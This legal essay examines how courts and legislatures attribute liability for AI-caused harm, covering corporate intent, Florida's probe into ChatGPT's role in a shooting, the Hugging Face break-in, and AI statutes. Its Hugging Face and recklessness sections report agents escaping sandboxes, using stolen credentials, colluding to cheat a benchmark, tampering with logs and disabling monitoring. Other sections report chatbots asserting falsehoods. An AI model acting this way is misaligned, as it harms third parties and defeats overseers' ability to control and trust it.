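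Legislatures could repeal the bans, but punishment would remain a problem. A court cannot imprison software, and a system has no money unless its owner provides some. Hallevy suggested equivalents, such as deleting a system in place of execution and taking it out of use for a time in place of prison. Deletion achieves little if the developer keeps a copy, or if the same model is running under another name. If the system is permanently lost, the developer bears the loss, and a court could have fined the developer directly. Supporters of direct liability can still argue that a conviction expresses condemnation in a way that a fine on someone else does not, though it is unclear whether convicting a program would give victims much comfort.

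Critics also fear that developers would escape liability by blaming the machine. Mukherjee and Chang describe this as the main risk of AI personhood, since a company could blame a "person" that has no assets and that it designed itself. Convicting the system would not automatically protect its developer, just as convicting a company does not protect its executives, and Hallevy wanted to punish humans as well. But the developer would have a new argument in court, that the system's own decision broke the causal chain between the developer's conduct and the harm. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering "electronic persons" who would be responsible for the damage they caused. The European Commission did not adopt the idea, and an EU advisory committee warned that it would create a moral hazard.

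### Risky agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the opposite assumption in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), comparing AI programs to agents that have no intentions but can still harm people. As Gervais and Nay summarise their argument, the law can either ascribe an intention to such agents or hold the actors involved to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Ayres and Balkin favour objective standards for the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI, so that a business cannot lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program.

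A court would ask what a reasonable person in the builder's position would have done before letting an agent write to customers. Such a person might have checked the first few letters or told the agent not to claim any official status. The court would also ask whether the developer had tested for impersonation and fixed any problems it found. Courts can answer both questions without a theory of machine minds, and they have long answered similar ones about employees and equipment.

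This approach works well for civil claims and for offences based on negligence. It cannot replace the mental element of an offence that requires more than negligence, such as the federal offence of impersonating an officer. A legislature could create a new offence of careless deployment, but a court could not treat carelessness as knowledge under the impersonation offence.

Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for denying that AI can have intentions, but both pairs want humans and companies to bear the responsibility. They differ mainly over whether it helps to call the machine's behaviour intentional. In the builder's case it adds very little, because the records of earlier letters show that impersonation was likely, whether or not anyone says that the agent "intended" it.

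### Behaviour as evidence about the company

Courts already use the behaviour of something without a guilty mind as evidence about the person in charge of it. If a dog has bitten three visitors, a court can infer that its owner knew it was dangerous without deciding whether the dog meant any harm. Gervais and Nay use this comparison, but add that a dog's owner did not design the dog. An AI system's behaviour may also be evidence about the choices made in building it.

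Mukherjee and Chang turn this idea into a method they call "operational agency". They look at three features of a system, and each is evidence about the humans behind it:

- **Goal-directedness** is evidence of intent. If developers rewarded a system for getting around copyright protection, they probably wanted it to do so. If they told it to maximise engagement at all costs, they may have been reckless or negligent about the harm that followed.
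- **Predictive processing** is evidence of foresight. If a system's own logs warned that an output was risky, its developer will struggle to call the result unforeseeable.
- **Safety architecture** is evidence of care. A court can compare the safeguards that a developer installed with those it could reasonably have afforded.

They then propose mapping the connections between developers, businesses, users and AI systems, so that a court can trace how each one's choices contributed to the harm. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was innocent, so the map would direct attention to whoever designed the agent to work that way.

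The method is sensible for goals that humans deliberately set. Mukherjee and Chang go further and call a system's goal-directedness the "operational will of its human creators", which is not always true. OpenAI's agents looked for answers to cheat a test, but that does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to. A court should separate what the developer rewarded, which can show purpose, from what the system learned to do, which shows at most a risk that the developer knew about or should have discovered.

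Their account of foresight also needs a limit. They suggest that a developer who trains a system on material describing a risk cannot later claim ignorance of that risk. But large models learn from text that includes descriptions of nearly every known crime and fraud, so by this reasoning a developer would have foreseen almost everything. A logged warning that a system is claiming to be a marshal is much better evidence of foresight, if it predates the letter in question.

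Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a Florida suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what he planned. A court can test that claim by finding out what OpenAI's staff saw and when, without deciding whether ChatGPT understood anything.

Nippon Life also alleges that OpenAI was aware of Dela Torre's chats through its program for monitoring conversations. If an employee had read them and let ChatGPT carry on, Nippon Life would have evidence of a human's knowledge and would hardly need the argument in *The Phantom Agent*. If only software had scanned them, OpenAI would have held the information without anyone there knowing it.

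## When is the company behind the system criminally liable?

If only OpenAI's software had scanned Dela Torre's chats, whether the company itself knew what she was doing depends on how the law attributes a state of mind to a company. American and British courts have generally attributed to a company the state of mind of people who work there, under rules that differ on which people's guilt counts.

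### How a company becomes guilty

In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The railway argued that it could not be guilty of an employee's crime, but the Court answered that companies act only through their agents. Under the resulting federal rule, as Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains, a company is guilty if an employee commits an offence within the scope of their employment and intends, at least in part, to benefit the company. The employee can be quite junior, and it is usually no defence that they broke company policy.

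Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. On 31 occasions, a customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. A federal appeals court approved that instruction in 1987. Other courts are wary of finding a company guilty by combining what innocent employees knew, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the method in a civil case about false claims for government money.

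State law can be stricter about whose guilt makes a company liable. For most serious offences, the Model Penal Code holds a company liable only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

British courts traditionally looked for a "directing mind", which usually meant the board or someone to whom it had fully delegated its powers. In 1971 the House of Lords held that the manager of a Tesco shop did not qualify, so his failure to catch a wrongly priced packet of washing powder was not the company's. This test made large companies hard to convict because their directors seldom deal with such details. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 therefore added senior managers, who play a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. If one of them commits an economic crime while acting within their actual or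 apparent authority, the company is also guilty. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends this rule to all offences.

The lender whose voice agent claims to be a marshal would be hard to convict under any of these rules. The federal rule requires that an employee committed the impersonation, and none did. The British rule requires that a senior manager committed it, so widening the list of offences does not help. Pooling employees' knowledge could help a prosecutor prove that the lender knew about the false claims. Suppose an engineer knows that the agent invents job titles, a manager knows that it demands money, and a complaints clerk has heard it say "marshal". A court that followed the Bank of New England case could attribute their combined knowledge to the lender. But pooling does not establish an act or a purpose, and it includes only what humans know, so it fails if the only record of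 the call is an unread file.

### Algorithms as part of the company's mind

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed two ways around this. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) borrows the philosophical idea that a person's mind can include objects outside the head, such as an address book the person relies on instead of memory. Companies now use algorithms to make decisions that employees once made, such as who gets a loan. Diamantis argues that courts must therefore sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with software.

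His *Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes an attribution rule closer to the one in the 1909 case. A company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the company is liable as it would be for a human employee.

The first proposal could attribute far too much knowledge to a company. If OpenAI were deemed to know the contents of every conversation on its servers, it would know of every crime that a user has described there. Someone who owns an encyclopaedia does not know everything in it. The proposal is most convincing for a system that makes the company's own decisions, such as a bank's lending software. It is less obvious that the company is doing any thinking when a chatbot helps a customer write a motion.

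Diamantis's second proposal handles chatbots better, because OpenAI controls ChatGPT and profits from it no matter who is using it. Its weakness is that an employer is criminally liable only if the employee committed an offence, including its mental element. A court would still have to decide what the software intended, or convict the company without anyone having intended the crime. Diamantis could respond that American law already punishes companies for the crimes of disobedient employees they tried to supervise, but in those cases a human committed the crime. No court appears to have convicted a company on either of his theories.

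### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida prosecutors have started with the older law of complicity. In April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, which killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors had charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and reviewed his conversations with ChatGPT.

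Caputo (2026) reported in *Uthmeier investigating whether ChatGPT is criminally liable for FSU shooting* that the Florida Phoenix had examined more than 13,000 of Ikner's messages. Many were about his appearance and feelings of worthlessness. On the day of the attack, he asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at the university, how many victims it takes to attract national coverage, and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered the questions about coverage and timing. It also explained how to operate his guns, the last time about three minutes before the shooting.

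*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) notes that Florida law can treat anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal. This theory avoids one problem from the case of the builder's unpaid invoice, because here a human is accused of the main crime and OpenAI could in principle be his accomplice.

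OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The point about availability is weak, because a friend who looks up a building's busiest hour for someone he knows is planning a murder has helped that person, even if the information was public. A defence lawyer writing in the Daily Journal argues that a person who gave the same answers as ChatGPT would be an accomplice, since the shooter had made his intentions clear.

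That comparison assumes that the person intended the crime, because Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the crime be committed. A librarian who answered the same questions without suspecting anything would be innocent, and one who carelessly ignored alarming signs would still not be an accomplice. To hold OpenAI liable, a prosecutor must also show that a human at the company had that intent, unless the court accepts something like Diamantis's proposals.

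Just Security concludes that knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough for complicity, and that prosecutors need evidence of purposeful help. Two federal prosecutions of internet-era businesses illustrate the difference. Backpage, a classified advertising site, had staff who edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two of its executives pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three others on at least some charges. FedEx carried drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, according to its indictment, but it gave those customers the same service as everyone else. The Justice Department dropped that case four days into the trial.

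OpenAI's position is closer to FedEx's, because ChatGPT also answers hunters' and novelists' questions about guns. But FedEx delivered sealed parcels, whereas ChatGPT processed Ikner's questions and wrote the answers. That gives prosecutors a better argument that OpenAI provided the help, but it does not show that anyone there wanted a shooting.

The lawyers interviewed for AFP's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) considered charges based on recklessness or negligence more plausible. One of them, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, thought a strong case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and did not take them seriously enough. Charges of recklessness or negligence are often misdemeanours, but manslaughter is a felony in Florida and covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence". OpenAI could still argue that Ikner's decision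 to shoot, not its own carelessness, caused the deaths.

The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users who threaten others and on reporting crimes to the police, along with charts naming its executives and managers. These requests are consistent with a search for that sort of evidence. In September, Uthmeier said investigators were looking at what executives knew and what they intended by certain designs, and that he expected to issue more subpoenas soon (FOX 13, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*, 2026). He had not announced charges against OpenAI or anyone who worked there.

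The state has gone further in civil court. In June it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. In late September it asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). OpenAI is also defending private suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product. If ChatGPT is also not a person, as OpenAI stated in Chicago, it may be a service. Calling it a service may protect OpenAI from product liability, but it makes it easier to say that OpenAI itself supplied the answers.

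### A proposal without a bill

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier also proposed a new law that would not depend on complicity. It would impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI systems take part in crimes. He said "a chatbot cannot be charged" but the corporation behind it can. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state.

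Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's proposal would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes the system, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) noted that his office had not released full legislative language or specified what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove. Perry reported in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) that nobody had drafted the bill yet. Reynolds reported in *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026) that legislators could not consider one until March 2027 without a special session.

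The law's effect would depend on the missing mental element. If prosecutors had to prove that someone at the company meant to help, the law would add little to the existing rules on complicity. If they did not have to prove any mental state, a company could be guilty whenever a user tricked its chatbot into helping with a burglary, however good its safeguards were. Requiring recklessness would fall between these and match the questions Uthmeier is already asking about executives.

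"Participates" needs a definition too. A human takes part in someone else's crime by helping deliberately, but a chatbot can supply a useful fact in answer to an innocent-looking question. A legislature could make the test whether a human who gave the same answer would be guilty. It would then have to specify what that imaginary human knew, as Britain did for the imaginary driver. Including distributors is also a problem because an app store may control neither the model's training nor its safety settings.

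### The break-in at Hugging Face

In Florida, a human allegedly committed the crime with help from software, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without a human carrying out the attack. OpenAI was testing the agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, inside sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to be isolated from the outside world. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw and moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face in search of the test's answers.

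METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

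A human who did this to Hugging Face would very likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. One of its central offences applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information by doing so.

Lack of authorisation is the easier element to prove. It depends on whether Hugging Face gave permission, regardless of what OpenAI instructed the agents to do. Hugging Face lets anyone download its public files, but it had not opened its internal systems to OpenAI, and a stolen password does not give its user permission. The Act also covers people who exceed the access they have, which the Supreme Court read in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) to mean entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

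Unauthorised access is harder to prove, though precedent helps the prosecution. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many computers. He had misjudged how fast it would spread and had not chosen each machine it entered. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the government had to prove he intended unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage. A person can therefore access a computer through a program that finds its own targets.

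Morris, however, had designed his program to enter computers that he had no permission to use, whereas OpenAI's staff had told agents to find and exploit security flaws inside a test. That instruction does not mean the staff intended the agents to break into another company's computers. Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986 partly to protect people who enter someone else's computer by mistake. OpenAI has a strong defence unless an employee wanted the agents to leave the sandbox, or learned that they were inside Hugging Face and deliberately kept them running.

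Diamantis's employment rule might supply the missing intent, since OpenAI controlled the agents and the agents planned the intrusion. But the 1909 federal rule on companies also requires an intention to benefit the employer, and Just Security expects this to be a key question if courts apply the rule to AI agents. Agents that cheat on OpenAI's own test give it misleading results, much like an employee who cheats on a safety exam. A prosecutor could argue that the agents were pursuing a task OpenAI had set, but that stretches the meaning of "benefit".

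Hugging Face could bring a civil claim for its losses under the same Act, but it would still have to prove intentional access. The Act also expressly rules out claims for negligent software design, so an enforcer objecting to poor safeguards would have to use another law.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", meaning roughly that its conduct unreasonably interferes with the public's safety or other common rights. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

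Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a group of 15 states seeking an account of the break-in.

California's complaint is about decisions that people at OpenAI made, such as how to isolate the agents and how closely to watch them. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers, or even that the agents' actions count as OpenAI's. Employees also wrote the safety promises that the state says were deceptive. Because the case is civil, the state has to meet a lower standard of proof than a criminal prosecutor would.

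Knowledge still matters in the case, though. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. The court relied on evidence that the companies knew the paint was dangerous. That ruling may be why Bonta pleads that OpenAI acted "knowingly". But knowing that a testing method is unsafe is different from knowing that particular agents are breaking into a particular company, and it is much easier to prove from internal records.

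OpenAI can argue that an attack on one private company did not interfere with any right of the general public. Bonta answers that OpenAI's practices could also endanger critical infrastructure and institutions. OpenAI has also said that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published detailed reports since July, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions.

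### Can earlier incidents make a company reckless?

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). In a criminal case, such a history could help prove recklessness.

*People v. Knoller* (2007) provides an example of convincing warnings. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of her San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had threatened people or other animals, or been out of control, in about 30 earlier incidents. People had advised her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter. The California Supreme Court later held that the murder charge required her to know that she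 was endangering someone's life, but not to know that death was highly probable.

Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, whose fuel tank Ford allegedly knew was dangerous, but the jury acquitted the company. Arizona's decision not to charge Uber suggests that prosecutors are reluctant to treat a company's awareness of general risks as a crime.

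For OpenAI's liability, what the 80 incidents were and when staff learned of them matter more than how many there were. An agent that edits a file to cheat on a test gives some warning of dishonesty, but little warning of an attack on another company. An earlier escape from a sandbox is much more similar to such an attack. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had described agents escaping sandboxes to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. If OpenAI's managers knew of such escapes before 7 July, a prosecutor could argue that they recognised the danger.

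The argument that every laboratory has the same problem could help either side. Recklessness requires a gross departure from normal practice, and a problem shared by every laboratory suggests that OpenAI did not depart that far. But the argument also makes it harder for OpenAI to say that the risk was unknown.

A second break-in would put the company at greater risk of criminal liability. OpenAI now knows that its agents can leave a sandbox and attack a stranger's computers, and in October it disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If it ran a similar test with the same weaknesses, a manager who had read those reports would struggle to claim they were unaware of the risk. Recklessness would be much harder to prove if the company had fixed the known flaw and the agents found an entirely new one.

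Even then, recklessness would not be enough for the hacking offence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes some people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they intentionally gained unauthorised access. If escaped agents disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died, prosecutors could consider manslaughter without showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents inside the hospital's network. They would have to prove that the intrusion caused the death and that someone whose state of mind counts as the company's had consciously taken the risk. Pooling employees' knowledge would help prosecutors less here than it did against the Bank of New England, because employees who each saw one harmless-looking report may never have consciously ignored any danger.

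## Which laws already make a business answer for its AI's outputs?

A prosecutor in the hospital example would have to find someone whose guilty state of mind counts as OpenAI's. Most rules that already hold businesses responsible for AI outputs don't require this, because they create civil liability. Legislators have removed a defence that companies might raise, and Utah has made people guilty of offences they prompt an AI system to carry out. A New York bill would judge a chatbot's output as if a human had produced it. Even without a statute, courts have decided when a chatbot's words count as its operator's.

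To compare these laws, suppose a website charges tenants $20 a month for help with landlord disputes, and its chatbot runs on another company's model. A tenant uploads her eviction papers and asks when she must respond. The chatbot gives her a date two weeks too late, and nobody at the website wrote or saw it. She misses the real deadline, and the court orders her out without hearing her side.

### "The AI did it" as a defence

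Utah passed its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act in 2024 as part of the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149*. The Act's consumer protection rule is now section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under it, "it is not a defense" to a violation that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation". The rule covers only statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, which do not include the restriction on practising law.

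The rule also applies only if there has been a violation. Utah's main consumer statute, the Consumer Sales Practices Act, bans deceptive acts by suppliers, but many of the acts it lists are violations only if the supplier acted "knowingly or intentionally". The website's operator in the example could not blame the chatbot for the wrong date, but could still argue that nobody there knew it was wrong. The division would have a better case if the operator had advertised reliable deadlines after its own tests had shown frequent errors.

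Under the same chapter, a business must tell consumers that they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask, and the division can fine the business up to $2,500 per violation. A business avoids those fines if its chatbot identifies itself as AI at the start of a conversation and throughout. That protection does not cover false statements, so labelling the chatbot would not excuse the wrong date.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, has a wider reach. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). The tenant could therefore use the law against the model's developer as well as the website. But it applies only to civil defendants, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure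 accountability for AI harm* (2025).

Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company can argue that no one could have foreseen what its system would do, but not that the system acted by itself. These arguments are similar, and defendants will probably try to recast the autonomy argument as one about foreseeability. However, a company that argues foreseeability can be questioned about its tests and earlier complaints, which would not matter if autonomy were a complete defence.

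The tenant would probably sue for negligence. An older California provision, cited in the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316, makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. She would have to prove that the website's operator owed her a duty, that it was careless, and that she would have responded in time if she had known the right date. If she had no defense to the eviction claim, the mistake may have done her very little harm. The operator could also argue that she should have noticed the deadline on her court papers, or that the developer was partly at fault.

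Fraud would be harder to prove. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed deceit among the existing grounds for a lawsuit, but deceit requires someone to wilfully deceive another person and intend that person to act on the lie. AB 316 does not remove the need to prove that intent.

### Utah's offence by prompt

Utah's 2024 act also changed the criminal code. Under section 76-2-107, in the Utah Code's *Culpability Generally*, a person may be guilty of an offence if the person commits it "with the aid of a generative artificial intelligence" or "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" generative AI to commit it. StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) reported the change shortly before it took effect that May.

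The loophole was probably small, because prosecutors could already treat software as a tool, as they did with Coscia's trading program. The section mainly stops users from arguing that an AI agent committed the offence instead of them.

Its wording creates new problems. It requires the AI to "commit the offense", but software cannot be guilty of anything. A court would presumably read "commit" as "carry out the forbidden act", since the clause on prompting would otherwise never apply. It is also unclear whether "intentionally" applies only to "prompts" or to "otherwise causes" as well. If it applies only to "prompts", a developer could "cause" an offence merely by releasing a system that later does something unlawful.

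Other parts of Utah's code would limit the damage, because a defendant must still have the state of mind that the particular offence requires. If the offence specifies none, the minimum is normally recklessness, as in the Model Penal Code. Utah's test for knowledge is slightly easier to meet than the Code's, though, because it requires awareness that a result is "reasonably certain" rather than practically certain.

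Section 76-2-107, on AI, closely resembles the section before it, on offences committed with drones. The drone section requires the defendant to have control of the drone at the time of the offence. The AI section omits this condition, which makes sense because AI agents can work unattended for hours.

The definition of "generative artificial intelligence" comes from the consumer chapter. The Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024) covered systems that interact with "a person", but the current definition requires a system "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". Legislators may have accidentally narrowed a criminal rule when they rewrote the consumer one. A debt collector's voice agent still seems to qualify, but an agent that only looks for weaknesses in other computers may not. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the ordinary law about tools.

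No published decision appears to have applied section 76-2-107. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 131* (2024) also lets judges impose a heavier sentence on someone who knowingly used AI for substantial help with a crime.

Neither law would help the tenant, since a mistake about a date is not normally a crime, whoever makes it. Her landlord could be guilty of fraud under Utah law, though, if he had set up a chatbot to give tenants dates that were too late so that they would lose by default. It would be no defence that the chatbot had written the messages.

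### New York's imaginary human

New York's Senate Bill S7263 uses a hypothetical-person rule, as Nevada does for mental health care, but covers law and more than a dozen other licensed fields, including medicine, engineering and architecture. The original version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have forbidden a chatbot's "proprietor" to permit "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a licensing crime, or unauthorised legal practice, if it came from a natural person.

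Under that version, a court hearing the tenant's case would have asked only whether a nonlawyer would have broken the law by reading her papers and telling her the date. A nonlawyer who gives paid advice about one person's lawsuit probably does break it. She could then have sued for her actual losses, and might not have had to prove that the website was careless. The website would have broken the rule even if the chatbot had given her the right date, but she would have had no loss to claim for.

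Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, criticized this version in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). He objected that its sponsors presented it as a ban on impersonation, yet it applied to chatbots that never claimed to be professionals. It did not define "substantive" or say whether a business could "permit" an answer it knew nothing about. Roberts expected companies to disable useful features, mostly hurting people who cannot afford a lawyer. He also thought vendors might restrict tools lawyers use under their own supervision.

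These objections have force, especially the one about "permit", which could mean anything from strict liability to deliberate approval. Roberts is less persuasive when he calls the imaginary human unworkable. New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice covers only a "natural person", and he would rather amend it to address AI directly. But the Ninth Circuit had little trouble comparing Ziinet's bankruptcy software with human preparers. The comparison is difficult only when the offence depends on the human's knowledge or intent, and S7263 does not specify either.

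Roberts also complained that the bill exempts developers that license their technology to other businesses, and gave ChatGPT as an example. This is only partly right, because OpenAI would be exempt when the tenants' website uses its model but would still be the proprietor of ChatGPT, which it runs itself.

In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), its committee on AI backed the bill but worried that covering so many professions would create uncertainty and discourage legitimate uses. It suggested starting with the fields where bad advice most directly threatens health, safety or constitutional rights.

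The Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026. The New York State Senate's revised text keeps the imaginary human but changes almost everything around it:

| | Original version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot must do | Give a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlawful from a human | Impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be unlawful for a human |
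| What the business must do | "Permit" it | "Knowingly permit" it |
| Who can sue | Anyone, for actual damages | The attorney general |
| Main remedies | Damages, plus legal fees and costs if the violation was wilful | An injunction and up to $15,000 a day |
| Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | Required, but no defence | Required, but no defence |
| A user deliberately getting around the safeguards | No exception | The business is not liable |

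The amendment answers Roberts's main complaint but brings back a mental element. A business is "deemed to know" that a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a profession, so it cannot plead ignorance of the licensing rules. But an enforcer would apparently still have to prove that the business knew about the impersonation. The exception for users would also help companion services if a user broke their terms to create a fake doctor.

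The tenant would get nothing under the amended bill. Her chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer, and she could not bring the case herself anyway. If the chatbot had signed its reply with an invented lawyer's name, the attorney general could sue, but would need evidence, such as earlier complaints, that the website's operator knew about such signatures.

The bill is not law. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*, and the legislature's regular session ended the same day. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) lists it as still there. New York's two-year legislative term ends in December, so the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless legislators return and pass it first.

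### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

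In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if a human had given the information, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their employees tell customers at work.

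Rivers treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own, so he did not need agency law. Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. Rivers had almost no evidence about whether the airline had been careless, because it provided no information about how its chatbot worked. He found against the airline mainly because it could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

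The ruling is well known, but other courts do not have to follow it. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided it on written submissions, with no lawyers on either side. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but failed to produce them. A company that showed its testing records and a prominent warning might do better.

However, warning users that AI can make mistakes may not protect a business from liability. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) describes a German case in which Google's AI summaries falsely called two publishers scams. Google relied on such a warning, but the court held it liable. Google plans to appeal. The warning is a particularly weak defence against the publishers, whose reputations suffered because other people believed the summaries.

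The tenant could use Rivers's reasoning to argue that the wrong date was the website's own statement. Her reliance is easier to dispute than Moffatt's, because Moffatt relied on an airline for information about its own fares, whereas she relied on a website for a deadline that a court sets and usually states in its papers. But she was paying for legal help, so the website would struggle to argue that it was unreasonable to believe its advice.

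Prosecutors could use this reasoning to fill the gap in the conduct element. If a chatbot's words are the company's own, then Character Technologies claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and the lender claimed to be a marshal. But Rivers only had to find carelessness, so his decision gives prosecutors no way to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

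Song and Wu (2026), writing for the *People's Court Daily*, set out the court's four reasons for holding that the promise did not bind the company that developed and ran the chatbot:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to form or communicate its own intentions.
- Social expectations and business customs did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
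- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot generated.

The second reason distinguishes the case from that of B2C2's trading program in Singapore, whose owner had chosen the price it offered. That reason would be less convincing for a shop that uses a chatbot to negotiate with customers, because the shop has chosen to communicate its terms that way.

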